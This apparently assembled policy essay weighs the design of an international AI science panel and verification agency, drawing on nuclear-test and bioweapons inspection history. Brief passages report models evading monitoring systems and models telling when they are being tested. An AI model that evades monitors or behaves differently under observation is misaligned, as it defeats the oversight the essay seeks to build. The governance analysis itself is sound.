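Running evaluations inside secure facilities would avoid most of the delay. The panel would write a question, an institute or the agency would run the test, and only an agreed result would leave the building. This method suits questions about what a model can do, such as whether it can get past a particular monitoring system. It is less useful for discovering problems that nobody has thought to test for, and the examples of weak monitoring may have been such problems.

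Combining these options would be better than using any one alone. The agency could publish rates every few months, let a cleared group read the files behind them, and release the withheld evidence later. The group should also have the right to say whether anything was redacted and whether its conclusions depended significantly on that material, as METR did in its November assessment. The panel could then warn that the public evidence was too reassuring without revealing a company's secrets. Companies do not always give evaluators this much freedom. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests before publication.

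### Would governments still admit inspectors?

Publication makes it riskier for a government to consent to inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even the location or computing capacity of a data centre could reveal strategic information. The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network shares its readings with all members, but those readings come from sensors in the environment, while AI inspectors would collect information inside laboratories. A government that expected the next panel report to embarrass its leading company would have good reason to restrict what inspectors could see.

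Past weapons inspections suggest that governments also have to worry about leaks to rivals. In the 1990s, the UN Special Commission searched for banned weapons in Iraq using staff and intelligence lent by other governments. In early 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq. Iraq had by then stopped cooperating, and that December the Security Council replaced the commission with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI agency that published nothing could still lose access if a government believed its inspectors were passing secrets to rivals.

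Reports about compliance can also cause trouble. After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to make the attacks possible through its reporting. Iran had other reasons to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of publishing reports, but it is another reason to keep an AI panel out of accusations.

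The METR pilot is more encouraging, because four competing companies accepted a public report that they could not veto. They could remove their own secrets, and governments would probably want the same right. A treaty could let governments check a draft for confidential information but not change its conclusions, and require the panel to disclose any important deletions.

Governments would risk less if the agency passed findings about the technology to the panel and kept findings about compliance for its board. The panel needs to know that a certain kind of model can evade a common monitoring system, but not which company's monitoring failed. With so few frontier developers, readers would sometimes guess the company anyway. The United States and China might tolerate this if inspections exposed both of them equally, but a country with a single leading developer would have more to fear. The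 treaty would need to set these rules before inspections began, because a government that admitted inspectors on a promise of secrecy would probably withdraw its consent if the agency later shared their findings.

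## Who should sit on each body, and who should have the last word?

Governments would have to agree on those rules, so it matters which governments take part. The two bodies need different members. A panel gains authority by including every region, because a government is more likely to believe a report that scientists from its own part of the world helped write. An agency could start without most countries, but it would need the few that host frontier developers or make their chips. If the United States stayed out, inspectors would miss about three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

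### Should governments approve the panel's report?

Government approval makes a report harder to disown, but it takes time, and delegates may weaken findings they dislike. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, avoids this problem by letting governments comment on its drafts but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this approach would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards.

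While governments were still negotiating the UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 scientists would write a report each year. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would supply material on capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals.

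An Advisory Council of 40 governments would sit above the scientists. The General Assembly would elect its members for three years. Each region might have three or four reserved seats, with the rest open to any country. Morse and colleagues also want an understanding that the leading AI countries always get a seat. Their precedents are the IAEA's Board and the 36-country council of the UN's civil aviation body, which appoints that body's expert commission.

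The Secretary-General would propose the experts, and the Council would approve them. The experts would write an annual report, which the Council would also have to approve. Any government on the Council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The Council would try to adopt the whole report by consensus, but if it could not, a two-thirds majority would be enough.

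If all 40 governments voted, a two-thirds majority would be 27. Unlike in the IPCC, no single government could hold up the report. But 27 governments could rewrite a finding against the experts' judgment, and 14 could stop the Council from adopting the report. The IPCC's rule that every change must be consistent with the underlying chapters would be a useful addition. Even without it, readers would have some protection, because the working groups would publish their own drafts every six months without waiting for the Council, and anyone could see what the governments had changed.

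The General Assembly chose neither the council of governments nor the vote. The UN panel's 40 members serve as individuals and publish without approval.

### One report or two?

Pouget and colleagues proposed splitting the work because they concluded that no single process could be fast and technically deep while also winning every government's support. Their paper came out of a July 2024 workshop held by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Robert Trager worked on both this proposal and the later one with Morse and Lall.

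They wanted the UN to produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. This process would be slow and less independent, but they thought the negotiations themselves would be valuable because many of the officials involved would later work on AI policy at home or in other international talks.

A separate group of independent scientists would report more often, at least once a year, and only on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions the report addresses, but they would not edit the answers. The scientists could then use unpublished evidence after checking it and discuss future scenarios that government delegates would probably argue over.

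Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host for the second, independent report. They rated the network of national safety institutes strong at withstanding political disputes but weak on global inclusiveness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but China is not a member. The International Science Council, which brings scientific bodies together, is independent and inclusive but often raises money one project at a time. The UN could formally request the independent report each year as evidence for its own, as long as neither report had to wait for the other.

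They had advised against a purely scientific process under the UN, warning that it might dilute the content on risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The UN then created roughly that kind of process. There are now two fairly fast reports by independent scientists, the UN panel's and the International AI Safety Report, but none approved by governments.

That matters less if an agency exists. Governments on the agency's board would vote on thresholds and standards, so they would not also need to vote on the science. A board member could still reject a threshold by disputing the evidence, so the footnotes that Morse and colleagues propose are worth keeping. They would require a government to state its objection in writing before the vote on the threshold. The power to amend the text seems less useful, since governments could use it to remove an inconvenient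 finding before the agency had to respond.

A slower report that governments approved could still help in negotiating the treaty. It should stick to findings that will probably still be true in three years, for example that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. It should leave out estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, which may be wrong in six months.

### Which countries should run the agency?

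An agency could be open to every country, to a club of allies, or at first only to the United States and China.

| Membership | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every country | Outsiders get a vote on the rules | The leading powers may stay away |
| A club of allies | Controls most of the chip supply | Cannot reassure its members about China |
| The United States and China | Covers most frontier AI | No neutral member to settle disputes |

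States with equal membership can still have unequal influence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that all states can take part in the UN's work on AI but that their involvement varies, partly because some have far fewer diplomats than others. A universal body can also agree on a text without the country that matters most. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 while the United States was only an observer.

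Universal bodies also tend to have different priorities from selective ones. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements by how they admit members and what they emphasise. Those that require shared values concentrate on rights and safety, while those open to any country put more weight on development and sovereignty. The network of safety institutes had the narrowest membership of the fifteen. The coding involves judgment, but it suggests that countries that already agree on much else would find it easier to agree on an agency's safety rules.

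WAICO is a Chinese initiative with headquarters in Shanghai, open to any state. Its funding and voting rules were undefined when Guey and colleagues assessed it in June 2026. A month later, 29 countries signed its founding treaty, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). It aims to widen access to AI, so it is not a verification agency, but it gives countries that dislike an American-led club another organization to join.

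The United States has meanwhile been building a club around the chip supply. In November 2026, it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine other countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, and reports that the Netherlands was due to sign the following week. The signatories promised to protect sensitive AI technology from hostile actors and to set up working groups. Such a club could track chips well because its members make so many of them. But its purpose is to counter China, so it would be a poor place to negotiate with China about inspections.

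A US-China core would cover most frontier AI and deal with the rivalry that makes verification necessary. It may also be the only option open to the present US government, since President Trump in September rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. A bilateral deal need not involve the UN. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each can check and develop verification tools that both trust. They acknowledge that some of the methods are far from mature.

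Argentina and Brazil offer a small precedent. In 1991, they founded a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear sites. They then signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA. But neither country had nuclear weapons, and both were coming out of military rule and wanted to end their nuclear rivalry. García Herrero (2026) argues in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down.

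Any version of this arrangement would have to involve Taiwan, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. China would not accept Taiwan as a member state, but Taiwan would not need to be one. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

The most workable plan is probably to start with the United States and China, bring in the chip-making countries early, and let every member vote on standards. A new threshold could then require a double majority, meaning most of the members and most of the countries that host frontier AI or make its chips, to protect both groups. It would be hard to agree on who belongs in the second group. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If Japan, South Korea and the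 Netherlands joined, three votes out of five would be enough. But all three are American allies, so China would expect to lose far more often than the United States and would probably insist on a veto.

### Who could declare a breach, and who could block it?

A government under suspicion can interfere before any vote takes place. It can reject individual IAEA inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes obstruction harder at the start of a challenge inspection. Its Executive Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection and needs a three-quarters majority to do so, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. But no member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so a good voting rule does not make governments willing to accuse each other.

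An AI agency could use a similar vote for breaches. The inspectors' report would become the board's finding after thirty days unless two thirds of the other members voted against it. On a board of 35, the accused country would need 23 of the remaining 34 votes to block the finding. When the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, only Russia, China and Niger voted against. Under this rule, Iran and its supporters could not have prevented the finding or delayed it for long.

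A determined country would look for another way to stop the process. In the World Trade Organization, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States could not block rulings, so it blocked the appointment of appeal judges. The appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A treaty for AI should therefore let inspectors and board officials stay in office until someone replaces them.

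The United States and China may refuse to join without a veto. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either of them could overrule the technical staff. If negotiators have to grant a veto, a veto over penalties would do less harm than one over the finding of a violation. Other countries could still use a published finding to decide whether to sell chips to the offender, but they would have much less to act on if the accused country could suppress it.

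How much risk to accept is a different kind of decision, because it affects people whose governments have little influence. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and governments. Such an assembly could advise the board on acceptable risk, but a veto would be less useful because the assembly could not make a government admit inspectors.

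### Companies as experts, witnesses and suspects

Both bodies need developers' knowledge and evidence, but inspectors would also be checking those developers. Morse and colleagues would keep developers off the Expert Committee by excluding anyone who works for a company or government or earns significant consulting income from one. Up to three members of each working group, or a fifth of a group of 15, could have ties to industry.

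The draft resolution on which Morse and colleagues built asked experts only to disclose their interests. Disclosure helps readers judge a report but doesn't change who writes it. The ban they propose instead would not cover former employees, some of whom may still own valuable shares in a developer. Read strictly, it could also exclude professors at state universities, where many Chinese AI scientists work. A rule based on current financial interests, including shares, would address conflicts of interest better than one based on employers.

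Morse and colleagues would give companies a separate industry council, which would meet the experts at least three times a year. The council could add a footnote to the annual report only if its members were unanimous. Since it would include small firms and users of AI as well as large developers, no single company could use a footnote to defend itself.

Companies may want more assurance before they share secrets. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, argued that a panel should protect corporate intellectual property and have no power to regulate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was a co-author. A panel without regulatory power would get more candid briefings, but companies would soon treat it like an inspectorate if it passed what it learned to an agency. Pouget and colleagues suggest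 that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the safety institutes, could collect company data and remove sensitive details before passing it on.

Companies should advise the agency on whether a rule is practical, but should not vote on it. The International Labour Organization does give employers a vote. Each country sends four delegates, two from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each votes separately. That works because unions have good reason to oppose the employers, but no equally organised group in AI has an interest in opposing the developers.

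Developers' position is mixed. Aguirre records that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council in September for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Six days later, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority would receive reports or impose penalties. Belfield finds an older reason for caution in the 1990s, when American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

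Inspectors have conflicts of interest too. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to write a damaging report about it. The agency could ban its staff from taking such jobs for two years after they leave, but it would have to pay them well enough to accept the ban.

### Who should pay?

A panel can run on a modest budget, but a donor can still influence it by threatening to withdraw funding. Suleyman and colleagues therefore want the panel to have a stable income, and Pouget and colleagues suggest money from both governments and philanthropies. Regular contributions from all members would be better than gifts, since donors choose what to support.

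An agency needs far more money than a panel, and its richest members would have the most to hide. If countries paid according to their share of AI computing power, the United States would provide about three quarters of the budget and could close the agency by refusing to pay. UNESCO lost over a fifth of its budget when the United States stopped paying in 2011, after the organisation admitted Palestine. A cap on each country's share, like the UN's limit of 22 percent, would reduce that danger.

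Governments could instead put a small levy on advanced AI chips. A levy of 0.1 percent on $400 billion of sales would raise $400 million, roughly what the IAEA spends from its regular budget each year. Few companies make these chips, so the levy would be easy to collect, and no parliament would have to vote on the money each year. But the agency's income would rise with chip sales, which might make its managers reluctant to support a limit on those sales.

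### Why would a country join?

Access to advanced chips is the strongest incentive to comply for countries that do not make their own. Belfield would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that comply, and argues that buyers could not get around this by stockpiling, because new generations replace old ones within months or years. The rule would affect less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so ordinary electronics would be exempt. But it would do little to persuade the United States, which designs the leading chips, and it would encourage other countries to find substitutes.

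Access to models is a weaker reward. Ho and colleagues describe a partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that private firms serve badly, and suggest offering membership to governments that accept safety rules. They acknowledge that a model useful enough to attract members may be dangerous to share widely. Many poorer countries would also need electricity, training and local businesses before a model helped them much.

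Market access is the only inducement that also works on the leading powers. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI controls, wants every country to close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements. A small country that did this alone would mostly hurt itself. If the European Union, India and Japan did it together, American and Chinese developers would lose some of their best customers and have a reason to ask their own governments to join.

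Countries outside the core have good grounds to object, because to buy chips they would have to accept inspectors under rules written by a few rich countries. Belfield acknowledges the comparison with the nuclear treaty, which lets some states keep a dangerous capability and denies it to others, and expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the limits. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records that the Group of 77 and China asked for the "full and equal participation of all States" during the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact.

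A common reply is that outsiders often adopt a club's rules willingly. Ho and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members whose anti-money-laundering standards many other countries follow because they find them useful. But those countries are also under pressure to comply, because a country that ignores the standards can end up on a published list that makes banks wary of it.

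Outsiders may not be strong enough to demand better terms. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He is right about most of them, but the Netherlands and South Korea make equipment and memory that frontier developers cannot easily replace. They could ask for board seats in return for their chip records and press for other countries to have seats too.

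At first, few other countries would have anything to inspect, because most frontier AI is in the United States and China. But if the compute threshold fell sixfold a year to keep up with better algorithms, it would cover sites in dozens of countries within two or three years. Those countries should vote on the rules from the start. The agency should also inspect the United States and China first, and on the same terms as everyone else, to avoid the main grievance against the nuclear treaty, that its most powerful members face the fewest checks.

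## Has scientific agreement led governments to accept inspection?

Governments will bargain over seats and votes only if they want an agency, and in many proposals a scientific panel is meant to persuade them to want one. The argument is that governments disagree about AI's dangers partly because the evidence is thin and each government hears it from its own experts and companies. A panel that they all helped to appoint would give them a common account. Once they accepted it, they would be more willing to admit inspectors to avoid the danger. A panel also costs little and threatens nobody, so governments can agree to one while they still distrust each other. The UN Advisory Body also chose to begin with a panel.

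Members of the ozone treaty agreed to limits after research, which seems to support the argument, but they never agreed to inspectors. Arms control is a harder test because governments asked scientists directly about inspection, and four cases show what happened next. In each, the scientists could agree on two different things: that the danger was real, and that cheating could be detected.

### Atomic energy, 1946

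In January 1946, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries, the eleven on the Security Council plus Canada. It had to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons, keep atomic energy peaceful and protect countries that obeyed the rules from those that cheated. Hiroshima had been bombed five months earlier, so the Commission's members didn't need a panel to tell them that atomic weapons were dangerous.

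The UN Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific committee whether effective control of atomic energy was possible. According to the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the scientists found nothing in the available facts to suggest that control was technologically infeasible. They said they were not judging whether it was politically feasible, and they recommended no particular system.

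The Commission then worked out what control would require at each stage of production. At uranium mines, inspectors could catch diversion if they had unrestricted access and could weigh and test the ore themselves. At plants that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium, nobody could measure the material accurately enough to rely on the accounts, so an international agency would have to manage those plants itself. The agency would also have to stop anyone from accumulating the material for a bomb, because the Commission considered it "almost impossible" to detect the secret assembly of one.

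The technical answer was therefore yes, but each government would have to make a very large political concession by letting an international body run its most sensitive factories. The United States, the only country with the bomb, supported such a system but would give up its weapons only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first.

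The two sides also disagreed about the veto. The American-backed text said that no country could escape punishment for a deliberate violation "by veto or otherwise", and the Commission's working committee could not agree on those words. The Soviet delegate did not take part in discussing the draft report. Poland's delegate saw no benefit in any report until the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on the principles. The talks continued until 1948 without a result, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb the following year.

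Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these proposals for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They ask how sincere or cynical the participants in such talks will be. Historians still dispute whether Stalin would have accepted any inspection, and whether American leaders expected him to. A better report from the scientists could not have settled either question.

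### Nuclear tests, 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public, and both superpowers were discussing a ban. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused because he considered a test ban a political rather than a scientific matter. He soon gave way, but the Soviet side expected the experts to settle the details of a ban that was coming anyway, while the American side expected them to find out whether a ban was feasible.

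The experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and at sea. Underground tests were much harder, because a distant instrument records explosions and earthquakes in similar ways. The experts accepted only one method of telling them apart. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be upwards, while an earthquake pulls the ground down at some stations. This method needs clear signals from many stations.

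The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called Rainier. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that reliably detecting one-kiloton explosions would take about 650. The British suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, and the conference recommended a network based on it. The British expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated would take 20 visits a year and the Americans 100. The experts did not settle whether these visits would be automatic or subject to a veto.

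Formal negotiations began on October 31. That month the United States ran more underground tests, in a series called Hardtack II, and the results undermined the agreement. In January 1959, American diplomats told Soviet diplomats that the network would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons, and that earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size might be ten to fifteen times as common as the experts had thought. Hansard (1959) records that the British prime minister told Parliament the same month that the new information cast doubt on whether small underground tests could be detected. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts, described the new data as considerably more reliable than Rainier's.

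Supporters of a ban suffered a worse setback when Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it. They also refused to consider the Hardtack data because the Americans had not used the type of seismometer that the experts had specified. A second group of experts met in late 1959 but could not agree on a joint statement, so the Soviet, British and American delegations each wrote their own.

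Much of the American pessimism turned out to be wrong. In 1959, the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963 by the end of that decade, although nobody had built the network from Geneva.

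The experts also lacked a reliable way to convert seismic magnitude into explosive yield. In 1960, both governments were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, although they disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. Romney had apparently used the formula

magnitude = 3.9 + ⅔ × log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

which puts the limit at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for a typical explosion at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site, where the rock carries seismic waves better. A limit that looked equal would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground in 1960, but there was already a hint of the difference. In March it set off 660 tons of TNT underground in what is now Kyrgyzstan, and told the Americans that the seismic waves matched those of a 5-kiloton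 explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter did not accept this, because the Soviet side had given no details to confirm it.

The remaining dispute was about the number of inspections. In 1961, the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. In 1963, the two countries and Britain gave up on a complete ban and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and has no inspectors. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

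Better data in 1958 might have narrowed the gap, since the Americans wanted many inspections partly because they expected many suspicious earthquakes. But the Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors as potential spies, and more accurate seismology would not have changed that objection. Richards and Zavales point out that experts can estimate how much a network will detect, but whether that is good enough is a political question. The governments had never agreed how many small undetected tests they could tolerate, so they reopened the argument with each new set of data.

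Public alarm about fallout helped produce a ban on the nuclear tests that caused most of it, even though scientists disagreed about how harmful it was. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer, while the physicist Edward Teller replied that smoking shortened lives far more. The ban covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

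### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996

After 1958, scientists still met occasionally in Geneva. Console (2025), who took part for Italy, recalls in *The GSE Story* that after a meeting in 1973 two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a result. Sweden supported their idea of a continuous process, and in July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

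The Group included scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States, their allies and several neutral countries. Governments asked it to specify a network of seismic stations, the communications between them, and the centres that would process the data. They did not ask it whether a test ban was desirable or whether anyone had cheated. This narrow task probably helped Soviet and American scientists keep working together during years when their governments were not negotiating a ban.

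The Group tested its designs in three worldwide trials, each more demanding than the last.

| Trial | What the stations sent | Scale and organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Basic measurements, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was | Mainly over the world's weather-reporting network |
| 1991 | Full recordings as well as measurements | 34 countries, 60 stations and 42 consecutive days of data; four data centres |
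| 1995–2000 | Data for a single international centre | 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations planned |

The figures for 1991 come from the Group's report to the Conference on Disarmament. The four centres were in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States, so the two superpowers could process the same data and compare results.

The first two trials did not themselves lead to a treaty, which became possible after the Cold War ended. In December 1993, the General Assembly unanimously supported negotiations on a complete ban, and talks began the next month, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The negotiators had instructions to take the Group's work into account. In August 1995, France and the United States said they would accept a ban on even the smallest nuclear explosions. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test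 Ban*, describe the treaty as the product of "a window of political opportunity". All three worked on test monitoring at the Norwegian institute NORSAR, and Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary. The negotiators could use that opportunity partly because the Group had spent eighteen years preparing a design.

The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 10, 1996, by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Its monitoring system will have 337 facilities, including seismic stations, instruments that detect the sound of explosions in the oceans and the air, and instruments that sample the air for radioactive material. Technicians had certified 303 of the facilities by late 2021. The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

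The treaty is still not in force, because all 44 countries listed in its text must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued, among other things, that small tests could still escape detection. Two decades of joint research had greatly reduced that problem but had not eliminated it.

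A preparatory commission runs the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's sensors, but nobody can request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) describes the 51-member Executive Council that the treaty would create. At least 30 members would have to approve an inspection. Even then, as Ringdal and colleagues point out, member states would judge for themselves whether a state had broken the treaty. The IAEA's staff, by contrast, make their own technical assessments.

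In this case, scientific agreement therefore affected monitoring more than inspection. A government gives up little by hosting a seismometer, which records ground vibrations but not what happens inside a weapons laboratory. China, Russia and the United States all host stations, but none is currently bound to admit the treaty's inspectors.

### Biological weapons, 1992–2026

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, the Convention's members set up a group of experts called VEREX to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint".

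VEREX held four sessions between March 1992 and September 1993 and assessed 21 measures. These ranged from reading scientific publications and studying satellite images to interviewing staff, taking samples and monitoring factories continuously. For each, the experts considered whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

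The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could reliably show whether a country was breaking the Convention. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's purpose as well as the equipment. Some combinations of measures worked better. For example, if a country had to declare what a plant made, inspectors could compare the declaration with what they saw.

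Trial inspections suggested that secrecy was a manageable problem. Canada and the Netherlands carried out one at a large vaccine factory, and Britain carried out another at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. The group agreed by consensus that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention, a much weaker claim than that they would detect violations.

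A majority of members could call a conference to consider the report, and one met in 1994 and started negotiations on a legally binding protocol. In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime*, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) count 24 negotiating sessions between 1995 and 2001. The draft protocol still contained more than 1,000 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. In 2001, the chairman, Tibor Tóth, who had also led VEREX, offered a compromise text. The United States rejected it in July, and the negotiations collapsed.

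The American government argued that the protocol would be ineffective. According to Revill and colleagues, it also wanted to protect secrets about its defences against biological attack, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial information. Other major powers shared some of these concerns. Most Western governments had already switched from the term "verification" to "enhancing confidence".

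The VEREX findings did little to help supporters of inspection answer the charge that it would be ineffective, since the experts had found every measure inadequate alone. But better methods would have strengthened the objection that inspections would expose secrets, because inspectors who could identify everything growing in a laboratory would also learn more about a company's products or a country's vaccines.

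Members tried again in 2022, when they set up a Working Group on strengthening the Convention. Its instructions did not go as far as creating a scientific body and a verification body together, though it is sometimes seen as an attempt to do so. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the Convention's meetings, lists seven topics for the group, including compliance and verification. Members proposed only two new mechanisms, one to review developments in science and technology and one to promote international cooperation. They left open whether a compliance mechanism would follow.

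The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven sessions from March 2023 to December 2025. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes modest progress at the eighth session in February 2026. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that negotiations moved faster at the second-to-last session in August, but that much remained to be done before a December deadline. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August session ended with only a brief procedural report, and the draft had reached its seventh revision by the end of the month.

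When the group met again in December, António Guterres warned that AI could dramatically increase the biological threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). Members had still not created either mechanism. They are negotiating one report on all seven topics, so a dispute over verification can also delay the science review. Governments designing an AI panel and agency could avoid this by negotiating the two separately.

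### Which kind of agreement mattered?

| Case | Was the danger accepted? | Could cheating be detected? | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | Only if an agency ran the most dangerous plants | No international control |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–63 | By much of the public; scientists disputed its size | Experts agreed in 1958, then fell out over new data | A partial ban without inspectors |
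| Nuclear tests, 1976–96 | Widely | Yes, except for very small or muffled tests | Worldwide monitoring; a treaty with inspections that is not in force |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Not reliably | No verification protocol |

In all four cases, governments broadly accepted that the weapons were dangerous, so agreement about the danger cannot explain why the results differed. Agreement about detection fits the results better. The Group of Scientific Experts had the best evidence that its methods worked, and its design is the only one that governments built. In 1946, though, the scientists' finding that control was feasible did not bring the two superpowers closer to agreement.

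Scientific agreement on the danger probably helps to start negotiations. Agreement that violations can be detected then removes doubt about detection as both a good reason and an excuse for refusing inspection. It does not persuade a powerful government that wants to keep its weapons or its secrets. Politics also affected the science, because governments decided which research to fund and how much certainty to demand.

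Four selected cases are weak evidence for a general rule. In all four, scientists had a formal part in the debate over inspection, and the selection leaves out the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members did accept inspectors. Including those two would show more governments accepting inspection, but it would not strengthen the argument that a panel should come first. The IAEA offered nuclear assistance in return for inspection. Revill and colleagues quote the former weapons inspector Nikita Smidovich, who thinks the United States accepted the chemical treaty partly because its chemical industry did. The biotechnology industry never gave the biological weapons treaty similar support.

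The cases also cannot show whether a panel could persuade governments that doubt the danger. None of the expert groups had that job, though many proposals make it the main job of an AI panel. The ozone and climate panels are better evidence. Both helped governments agree that there was a problem, but neither led them to admit inspectors who could search for undeclared sources.

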